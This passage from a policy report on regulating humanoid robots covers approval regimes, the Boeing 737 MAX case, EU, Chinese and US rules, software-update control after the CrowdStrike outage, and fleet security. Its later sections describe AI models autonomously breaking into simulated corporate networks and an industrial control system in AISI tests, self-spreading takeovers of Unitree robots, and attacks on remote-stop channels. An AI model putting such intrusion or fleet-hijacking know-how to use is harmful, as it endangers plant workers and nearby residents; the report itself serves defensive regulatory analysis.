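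In November the working party sent the forum a guidance document covering the whole process, including how to structure a safety case. An earlier proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would state that its examples are not compulsory and that assessors should judge each case on its merits. Judging case by case lets the rules cover designs nobody has thought of, but two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle. That matters to every country under Regulation 185, because an approval from a more lenient assessor in one country counts in the others.

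The Nimrod case shows what can happen when assessors only read documents. The UN rules protect against this better, because the assessor can run its own tests and the manufacturer has to keep reporting after approval. But an assessor still needs enough expertise to recognise a weak argument. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning that doesn't definitively validate the technology. That seems fair, given how much of the detail is still under discussion.

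### Using the rules for other robots

Much of the framework has little to do with roads, so a regulator could adopt those parts for humanoid robots with few changes. A humanoid's maker could have an audited safety management system, write a safety case, prove that its simulator is credible, fit its robots with recorders and report dangerous events.

Other parts of the UN rules would need rewriting for humanoids. A humanoid's operational design domain would have to name tasks as well as places, since carrying acid down a corridor poses different risks from carrying towels down it. Robots in a chemical plant also have no equivalent of the highway code to follow. The UN rules include detailed lists of how other road users, and even animals, might behave. Nobody has a similar list for humanoids, although a plant could start one from its accident reports and existing hazard studies. The benchmark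 of a careful driver would also need a replacement. Since no comparison with a single person covers fleet-wide failures, the safety case should include a separate claim about the whole fleet.

The UN experts' list of unfinished work matters just as much for humanoids. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan has proposed a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from seeing the road to deciding how to drive. Such models make it hard to find out why a vehicle did something or to reproduce the event. Humanoids with vision-language-action models have the same problem. Britain has suggested possible new requirements for how vehicles should behave when expected remote help doesn't arrive, which is what went wrong in San Francisco. The rules already forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, so an assessor could ask now what a thousand cars would do if they all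 lost their connection.

National versions may differ. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told the UN working party that its rules would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions. The United States is updating voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, management systems and remote help, and is taking comments until July 2027. A robot regulator could borrow from either approach. Detailed rules suit hazards that engineers understand, such as the stopping distance of a heavy arm. A safety case is probably a better starting point for a learned controller.

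Monitoring may be the most useful part to copy, because it can keep testing a safety case after approval. Near misses are far more common than disasters. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Warning signs like this help less with catastrophes that come without near misses, such as a hijacking.

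The chemical plants would report each time a robot tried to open a wrong valve, even if the lock held and no gas escaped. The safety case allows one attempt a year at each plant, or ten in total. If the plants reported 30 in a year, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The regulator would know that the first claim was false, perhaps thousands of years before it could have learned this from the rate of gas releases.

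## Approving a robot: who examines it and who signs

Someone has to examine the safety case for the chlorine plant and decide whether its 50 humanoids may start work. That could be the robots' maker, a private certifier, a government agency that approves the robot's design, or an agency that licenses each site.

### Four ways to approve a machine

| Arrangement | What the examiner sees | Who pays | Who can refuse |
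|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's declaration | Everything, but the examiner works for the maker | The maker | Only the maker, until an authority steps in after sale |
| Outside certifier | What the maker submits, plus any tests and factory visits | The maker, as the certifier's customer | The certifier |
| Government type approval | The design and test results for one model, often through delegates | The maker, taxpayers or both | The government |
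| Site licence | The design, the place, the staff and the emergency plan | The operator, through fees | The regulator, separately for each site |

Most machines reach the European market on the maker's own declaration. The maker checks the machine against the legal requirements, files the evidence and attaches a CE mark. Authorities can order the machine off the market later if it proves dangerous. This works reasonably well for machines that injure one person at a time, because authorities can learn from early accidents. But if a robot causes a chlorine release, its first accident may already be the catastrophe the regulator most wanted to prevent.

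An outside certifier is more independent than the maker, but the maker chooses and pays the certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV announced its visits, and the company hid the silicone before the inspectors came. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of trouble.

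To keep certifiers honest, the European Union's Machinery Regulation bars them from designing, selling or advising on the machines they assess. It also bars them from basing assessors' pay on the number of assessments completed or their results. But manufacturers still pay the certifiers, and can take their next product to a competing certifier.

Nuclear regulators examine more than other regulators do. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design once and then license each site where a company wants to build it. The site review covers the nearby population, the company's ability to run the plant, and local dangers such as earthquakes. The NRC also licenses each control room operator. Applicants pay roughly $300 an hour for its reviewers' time.

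The NRC can refuse an application simply because information is missing, since the applicant has to show that the reactor is safe. In January 2022 it turned down an application from the reactor company Oklo, which hadn't supplied enough detail about possible accidents or about how it classified its safety equipment.

Licensing every site would be far too expensive for ordinary robots. Suppose a review takes 2,000 hours, which would cost $600,000 at the NRC's rate. Reviewing the ten chemical plants would cost $6 million, or $12,000 for each of the 500 robots. If the other 99,500 robots work in groups of ten, reviewing their 9,950 sites would cost about $6 billion. Type approval is much cheaper because one examination covers every copy, but examiners learn little about where the copies will work.

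### The Boeing 737 MAX

Type approval can also fail when the government leaves too much of the examination to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016.

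The 737 MAX updated a 1960s design with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres, these engines made the nose rise too easily. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Two vanes measured the angle at which air met the wings, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that vane gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb. A pilot could correct this with a switch, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

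As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second kind of sensor to confirm the manoeuvre, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second sensor and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The aviation rule that no single failure may lead to disaster applies only to failures rated catastrophic, so the lower rating allowed Boeing to rely on one vane. Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. It had tested how pilots coped when the tail moved by itself, but not when this was combined with the false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty vane would also cause. A House of Representatives investigation found that one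 of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change that made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot-training requirements did not. At Boeing's request, the FAA left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The following year, a jury acquitted one of them, the only person prosecuted.

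On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond. In December, the FAA estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

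Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its pilots had cut the power to the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. Even pilots who knew about MCAS could not reliably do what Boeing's safety assessment assumed.

More direct checking by the FAA might not have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and worth keeping, with improvements. Manufacturers' engineers usually know an aircraft best, and airliners approved this way had an excellent record. But the delegates depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

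Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can act on an aircraft's critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates decisions on critical design features. The law also requires airliner manufacturers to have safety management systems.

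Better design approval doesn't catch mistakes made in building an aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. Robots with an approved design would likewise need checks on how the factory builds each one.

### The same conditions in robotics

Robot makers already have several of Boeing's problems. A humanoid that chooses valves by reading labels with one learned model depends on a single source of information. Adding cameras doesn't change this, because the same model interprets all the images. Software also keeps gaining abilities after engineers have rated its hazards. A controller that only reads gauges in January may be turning valves by June, which would make its original hazard rating as out of date as MCAS's.

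Makers also tend to assume that a person will intervene in time. In the barrier plan for the chlorine plant, an open valve releases 3 kilograms a second. If the maker assumes that a worker will press the stop button in four seconds and the worker takes ten, another 18 kilograms escape before the shut-off valve starts to close. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars needed an answer from remote staff who were already overwhelmed. A regulator should ask for timed drills in which ordinary workers respond while alarms are sounding and several robots are malfunctioning at once.

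A maker's classification can also determine how closely others examine a system. By rating MCAS as less than catastrophic, Boeing made a weaker design acceptable and drew less attention to it. Robot makers have a similar opportunity under EU machinery law, because outside assessment depends on whether a learned system performs a safety function.

The problem is also worse in robotics than in aviation. The FAA had decades of experience, detailed design rules and independent accident investigators to learn from, and it had an examination process to delegate. In most of robotics, the maker's declaration is the only step in approval.

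### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. The original text gave 14 January, but an official correction moved the date, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) adds that the recent delays to the EU's AI Act do not postpone the regulation.

Makers will still sign for most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need an outside assessor. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, whether sold separately or built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessor has to examine only that system.

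This could leave the most dangerous part of the example fleet unexamined. Suppose a learned controller chooses and turns the valves, while a short hand-written program stops the robot when someone comes near. The program is a safety function because its purpose is to reduce a risk, but it doesn't use machine learning. The controller does, but it probably isn't a safety function, because its purpose is to get the work done. Neither would need an outside assessor, and the maker could sign for all 100,000 robots. Separating the two is good engineering, but here it would mean no outsider has to check whether the robot can tell one valve from another.

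If the robot instead used a learned model to spot people and stop, an assessor would probably have to examine that model. But the regulation's 38 definitions don't include "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a model that finished learning before sale no longer evolves. A regulator should reject that argument, since a model is just as hard to inspect after it stops learning.

The European Commission can close the gap by adding humanoids to the list. To be added, a category must pose a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids seem to meet both of these further conditions, since the relevant ISO standards are unfinished. If a single EU country reports a concern about a missing category, the Commission must assess the concern immediately but doesn't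 have to act on it.

### How the AI Act fits in

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules would apply directly to machinery, on top of machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to another part of the act's annex, where only a few of the act's articles apply. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What happens |
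|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation takes effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as some AI in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. They must also cover record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, explains that the maker should then need only one conformity assessment. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

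For up to 18 months after January 2027, a maker may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation without these additions. Some rules would still apply to learned controllers, because the regulation already requires machines with self-evolving control systems to stay within a defined task and space, and someone must be able to correct them at any time. But a humanoid's maker could define the task very broadly. The new requirements may also come late, since either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the Commission's text.

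The new requirements may not apply to the valve controller at all. They cover AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. For AI in products, that classification has depended on whether the product's own law requires an outside assessor. If the controller doesn't need outside assessment, the extra rules on oversight and incident reporting wouldn't apply to it either. The Commission could prevent this by adding humanoids to the list of machines that need an assessor.

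How the Commission treats robots already on sale also matters. Under the AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the machinery requirements include the same exemption, a single humanoid sold in July 2028 could exempt thousands sold later.

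If a robot complies with the Machinery Regulation, national governments can't keep it off the market for reasons the regulation already covers, but they can set rules to protect people where it works. A country could let the maker sell all 100,000 robots and still require permission before any of them works beside a chlorine tank. The plant also has to meet the Seveso rules on major accidents, and the chemical authority can prohibit the plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

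### China's planned standards

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that one concerns ethics. The others cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

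None of the nine standards is in force, because the ministry is consulting on whether to start writing them. Once the authorities approve a plan, the responsible ministries still have to organise the drafting, a further consultation and a technical review, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice about other mandatory standards. Makers may then get time to adapt, as with China's standard for driverless cars, which takes effect 11 months after it was issued.

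Once mandatory standards apply, Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet them. But China requires outside certification only for products on a separate list, so even under the nine standards, makers could still test their own robots.

The proposals cover companionship in more detail than chemical plants. The ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on, and would prohibit them from encouraging users to depend on them emotionally. UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, three of the companies it would regulate, are helping to draft it. They know the machines well, but they would benefit from requirements that their current models can meet.

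The most useful proposal for the example fleet may be the tamper-proof identifier on each robot, which the ministry wants so that investigators can trace ethics incidents to whoever is responsible. If a separate rule required plants to register the robots they use, a regulator could also find the 500 near chemical tanks. Liu notes that China's broader system of humanoid standards, launched earlier in 2026, sets priorities in six areas but doesn't require regular reports on where robots work.

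China is also planning standards for particular workplaces. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports that the ministry sought opinions in July on technical requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in substations, so grid companies have a reason to want robots with legs. The proposals would be industry standards, which are voluntary under Chinese law. A similar standard for chemical plants could address valves and corrosive liquids, but plants could ignore it unless the government made it mandatory.

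Chemical plants in China need their own safety licences. An official reviewing a plant's licence could ask about the humanoids now, without waiting for the nine standards, but would have no humanoid standard to judge them by.

### The United States

No federal agency has to approve a humanoid before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a household robot proves dangerous. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards, but it has no specific standard for robots. It does require some electrical equipment used in workplaces to be certified by a private laboratory. A laboratory might therefore examine a humanoid's battery and charger while nobody outside the manufacturer examines its controller.

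The rules are stricter at chemical plants. OSHA's process-safety standard applies to plants with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and this plant has 30 tonnes, more than 40 times that. The plant must analyse its hazards and review significant changes before making them, and bringing in 50 humanoids should count as one. The Environmental Protection Agency also requires a plan for accidents that could harm the neighbours. But the plant carries out these reviews itself and doesn't need either agency's approval before using the robots.

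Recent congressional bills on humanoids have dealt more with competition and security than with approval. The American Security Robotics Act, as introduced in 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and certain other countries. A proposal for a national commission on robotics would mainly study the industry's competitiveness. Neither would require anyone to examine an American humanoid before it started work in a private plant. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

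Some in the industry would prefer voluntary standards to binding rules. According to Le Fil Robotique, Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has called for such standards and for industry-led safety frameworks instead of regulation that binds companies. Voluntary standards can appear faster and draw on makers' knowledge, but they offer much weaker protection against a company that declines to follow them, and a single careless maker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

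San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, has gone further than Congress. On 11 August 2026 its supervisors unanimously passed a resolution on commercial humanoids. It directed county staff to draft an ordinance, as KQED explains, but did not itself impose the permits and emergency kill switches that ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) describes as "new requirements". Ray Mueller, the supervisor who proposed the resolution, was particularly worried about lithium-ion battery fires and wanted permit fees to pay for special firefighting equipment.

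The supervisors voted 4–0 on 15 September to advance the resulting ordinance. It covers only the unincorporated areas outside the county's cities, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reports that it applies to partly autonomous robots with lithium-ion batteries and cameras or sensors, in places open to workers or the public. Businesses would have to disclose safety information and say how they would treat workers who lose their jobs. They could move those workers to jobs with equal pay, give them 60 days' notice and severance, or pay into a retraining fund. As of 18 September, the supervisors had not yet given final approval to the ordinance, which would take effect 30 days after they do.

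County permits could show officials where humanoids are working, which no federal rule does. But neither account of the September ordinance mentions a kill switch, and a county official would struggle to judge a learned controller. The permit is also required only for battery-powered humanoids, although one powered by a cable would be just as dangerous to the neighbours of a chlorine plant if it worked at the valve.

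### One robot, four sets of rules

| Place | The 99,500 ordinary robots | The 500 in chemical plants |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from 20 January 2027 | The maker signs, unless a learned system performs a safety function | The same, plus the Seveso rules and any national rules on use |
| China, December 2026 | None of the nine planned standards applies yet | The same, but the plant needs its own safety licence |
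| US, under federal law | No approval before sale | The plant reviews the change itself |
| Unincorporated San Mateo County, if the ordinance takes effect | Each business needs a permit | The same permit |

The table lists no clear requirement for an outsider to approve this particular robot for this particular plant, even though the danger comes from the combination of the two.

The nuclear arrangement could cover both. A national regulator could examine the robot's design once, including any learned controller that could release a dangerous substance, whatever the maker calls it. Each of the ten plants would then need a licence covering its own valves, barriers and staff. The other 99,500 robots would need only the design approval, if the maker could show they would stay away from such sites. The maker and the plant would apply together, using their joint safety case. If they couldn't explain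 how they had classified the controller's hazards, the regulator could refuse the licence, as the NRC did with Oklo.

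## Controlling software updates and keeping attackers out

A licence for the ten chemical plants would cover the version of the robots' software that the regulator examined. But the maker issues a new release every month, and each one can change the behaviour of all 100,000 robots overnight. An attacker who broke into the maker's servers could also send out a release. The regulator therefore needs rules on which changes require a fresh examination and how quickly a change may reach the fleet. It also has to decide how strong an attacker the maker must be able to resist.

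### Which changes need a new approval

The strictest rule would be to examine every release from scratch. At the roughly $300 an hour that the NRC charges, a 2,000-hour review of each monthly release would cost $7.2 million a year, or $72 per robot. The maker could probably afford that, but ten reviewers would need five weeks for each release, so the next one would arrive before they had finished. Testing would take even longer, because the safety case for the chlorine plant relies on 16 weeks of practice on dummy valves by all 500 plant robots. If the robots had to repeat this for every release, three releases a year would take 48 weeks.

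The European Union's Machinery Regulation is much more lenient. A change after sale, including a digital one, needs a new conformity assessment only if the maker had not planned it, it creates or increases a danger, and it calls for new protective measures. A maker that mentioned monthly updates in its original paperwork could argue that it had planned them all.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, offers a compromise. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device with AI can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. According to the law firm King & Spalding, FDA's 2024 draft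 guidance for all medical devices limited a plan to "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

For the example fleet, a plan might let the maker retrain the controller to read a new style of valve label, provided the new version misreads no more than one of 10,000 labels chosen by the regulator. The plan would not cover adding new tasks, such as teaching a gauge-reading robot to turn valves.

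Such plans work better for a program that reads medical scans than for a humanoid. Engineers can run a new scan reader on thousands of stored scans and compare its answers with the old version's. A humanoid's actions change what it sees next, so stored video can't show how a new release would behave. Retraining the controller on labels may also change how it grips a handle, and the maker might not think to test that.

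Car makers already have binding rules on software updates. *UN Regulation No. 156*, which dates from 2021, requires them to have an audited system for managing updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved or adds a function that the vehicle lacked at approval. The manufacturer must send changes that affect the approval to the authority, which either accepts them or asks for more tests. Inspectors can read the version of the approved software through a standard socket in the car, and a similar socket would be just as useful on a humanoid robot working near hazardous chemicals such as chlorine.

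The weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first judgment about each update. Boeing got a similar judgment about MCAS wrong, even though its engineers knew exactly what they had changed. The maker of a learned controller may not know exactly what an update has changed.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a small file to the Windows computers it protects, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. By Microsoft's count that was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live for 78 minutes. That is an average of about 109,000 computers a minute, more than the number of robots in the example fleet.

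CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake made five months earlier. In February, CrowdStrike added a feature in which one part of the program was written to use 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first few files accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never looked it up. The July file required a particular value, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for new files missed the error because it was also written as if there would be 21 items.

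Certification didn't catch the fault either. Each new version of the program goes through a Microsoft testing scheme, but the tests use whichever files are current at the time, so they don't cover files released later. CrowdStrike describes those later files as configuration data rather than code. The same distinction could do more harm in a robot, because a learned controller's behaviour comes from billions of stored numbers, and a new map or list of permitted valves can change what a robot does as much as new code can. Regulation 156 avoids this problem by counting changes to configuration settings as software updates.

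The regulation would have been less useful against the outage itself. It requires that a car can restore its old software or reach a safe state if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, but CrowdStrike's file installed correctly and crashed the computers afterwards. The regulation also doesn't require staged release, in which an update goes to a small group first and reaches everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike had not used staged release for files of this kind, but it now sends them to a test group and then to progressively larger groups, pausing between groups to collect data. The July fault crashed computers so quickly that a test group of a few thousand would probably have revealed it within minutes.

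Repairing the computers took much longer than damaging them. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so they couldn't download a correction and someone had to fix them by hand. The number online took ten days to return to about 99% of its usual level. A humanoid lying on a warehouse floor could be just as hard to repair remotely.

### What a trial release can reveal

Staged release works less well for faults that take longer to appear. A trial on 1,000 of the example fleet's robots produces about 11,000 robot-hours a day. At that rate, the maker has a 96% chance of seeing a once-in-10,000-hours fault within three days. A once-in-100-million-hours fault would take an average of 25 years to appear in the same trial. Even if the whole fleet ran the new release, the fault would take about three months to appear, and by then the maker would have moved on to later releases.

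Suppose the maker spends a week on each stage.

| Robots with the new release | Robot-hours in the week | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,700 | Once in 2,600 hours |
| 1,000 | 77,000 | Once in 26,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 770,000 | Once in 260,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 7.7 million | Once in 2.6 million hours |

The hours also have to come from the right kind of work. A thousand robots picked at random would include about five from chemical plants, and those five would work a combined 55 hours a day. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of valve work would take six months, on average, to appear in that group. If the maker then updated all 500 chemical-plant robots, the fault would appear about every two days, on valves that hold back real chlorine. It would be safer to test each release on dummy valves and then update one plant at a time. At a week per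 plant, updating the ten plants would take ten weeks, so their robots would have to skip most of the monthly releases, which they probably should do anyway.

Some faults won't appear in any trial. A trial during an uneventful week won't show how a release behaves in a blackout, and a hijacker can write a release that works normally for a month and then launches an attack from every robot on the same day.

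Releasing updates slowly also creates risk. CrowdStrike designed its files to go out fast because attackers move quickly, and a robot maker that spreads a security fix over three weeks leaves most of its robots exposed in the meantime. Worse, attackers can study the first robots to receive the fix and work out what the flaw was. A regulator could allow a faster route, with stages of hours instead of weeks, for updates that only remove abilities. Switching off a radio or slowing the robots down may cause trouble, but it is unlikely to give them a dangerous new ability.

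### Flaws that spread from robot to robot

In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. The magazine knew of no earlier public attack on a commercial humanoid that was as serious.

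The researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had first contacted Unitree in May. Unitree stopped replying in July, so they went public. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. According to Pandaily, it also pointed out that its robots work offline by default, but that is little protection against a flaw that can be exploited over short-range radio. Makris warned that an attacker could also block later updates, which would keep the fix from reaching robots that had already been hacked.

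Unitree handled a later case better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes new flaws in the G1 that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found after about three months of work. Like the earlier flaws, they let a nearby attacker take control of a robot and could spread to others, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots. Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its own servers within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. A server fix protects every robot at once, but the flaws inside the robots are slower to fix because new software has to be installed on each one.

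Separate update groups don't protect against this kind of attack, because robots from different groups can stand side by side. If each infected robot took ten minutes to infect another, an attacker could control all 50 humanoids at a plant within an hour. Distance would protect the other nine plants until someone moved an infected robot there. The plants could add protection by removing or disabling short-range radios that the robots don't need.

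An attacker who goes through the maker's servers doesn't need to be near the robot. In a 2026 review also titled *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues sorted 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run large AI models. Their analysis covers cloud services, communication links and suppliers, because a compromised cloud service can feed false information to a robot whose own software is intact. Inspecting only the robot would not reveal the problem.

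### How quickly attackers are improving

Laflamme needed months and a good deal of skill, but AI models are making some kinds of attack much cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to get through a small, weakly defended one. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and AISI puts the model's median cost at $168.

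The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Models also still fail against the most difficult targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

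None of these tests involved robots, but a robot maker's servers are part of a company network, and whoever controls those servers may be able to send updates to the fleet. Attackers could also target the plants' own equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This result strengthens the case for the separate wiring in the chlorine plant's barrier plan.

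The speed of the change is a problem for safety cases. If a maker hired people to attack its servers in March 2026 and they couldn't get in, that was reasonable evidence of security at the time but rather poor evidence by December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin. Defenders can use the same models, though. Even at a hundred times AISI's cost per run, a maker could afford to attack its own servers before every monthly release, and a regulator could require it to.

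### Defining the attacker

Cars also have a cybersecurity law. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as published in the EU's Official Journal, requires a manufacturer to have an audited security management system and to assess a long list of threats, including dishonest staff, break-ins at the manufacturer's servers and stolen keys for signing updates. The approval authority then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it also interviews people involved, which it doesn't do under conventional vehicle rules.

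A robot regulator could copy most of the list. The reporting schedule is harder to justify, because manufacturers normally have to report new attacks and the state of their defences only once a year. The rules are still changing. The April 2026 agenda of the UN's expert group included a review of cybersecurity and software requirements for driverless systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation 155 leaves the manufacturer to judge how capable its attackers might be, whereas US nuclear law specifies the attacker. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules describe a "design-basis threat", the attack that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. It includes a well-trained armed group with help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. About every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's defences under NRC supervision.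 Operators don't have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job.

A similar definition of the attacker would improve the mock hijackings in the chlorine plant's barrier plan. Without one, the plant could pass by hiring a weak hijacker. The regulator might specify an attacker who controls all 50 robots, has an accomplice at the maker with access to the update keys, and uses the best AI model on sale. The regulator would need to revise this definition every few months as models improve, whereas the NRC can leave its own unchanged for years. The definition also wouldn't cover the hostile state in RAND's hijacking scenario, so the plant would still need barriers that work regardless of who controls the robots.

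The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products rather than defining the kind of attacker they must withstand. It covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Since September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. From December 2027, products must have no known exploitable flaws when sold, and makers must normally provide security fixes for at least five years.

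The act would make it harder for a company to ignore researchers as Unitree did, because makers will need a contact point and a policy for handling reports of flaws. But a researcher's discovery of a flaw doesn't by itself trigger the 24-hour deadline. The act requires only security appropriate to the risks, and makers can assess most kinds of product themselves, probably including ordinary humanoid robots.

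That is a reasonable standard for robots in warehouses and shops, because no regulator could stage mock attacks on every connected product. The nuclear method is justified at the ten plants and at the maker's update servers. An attacker who controls those servers can reach every robot in the fleet.

### The remote stop as a target

If a hijacker got in anyway, a remote shutdown of the kind RAND proposes might end the attack. But anyone who stole the shutdown key could stop the whole fleet, or threaten to unless paid a ransom. Regulation 155 lists immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting, among the functions that attackers might manipulate.

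A separate channel that can only stop robots adds less danger than it seems to, because someone who can send the fleet a software release can already stop every robot or do much worse. But the channel does create more keys to steal, especially if police forces, plant operators and regulators all want a key.

The channel can either send robots a signal to stop or keep sending them the permission they need to run.

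| What goes wrong | Robots stop on command | Robots run only with permission |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker blocks the signal | Hijacked robots keep going | All the robots affected stop |
| An attacker steals the key | The attacker can stop robots | The attacker can keep hijacked robots going |
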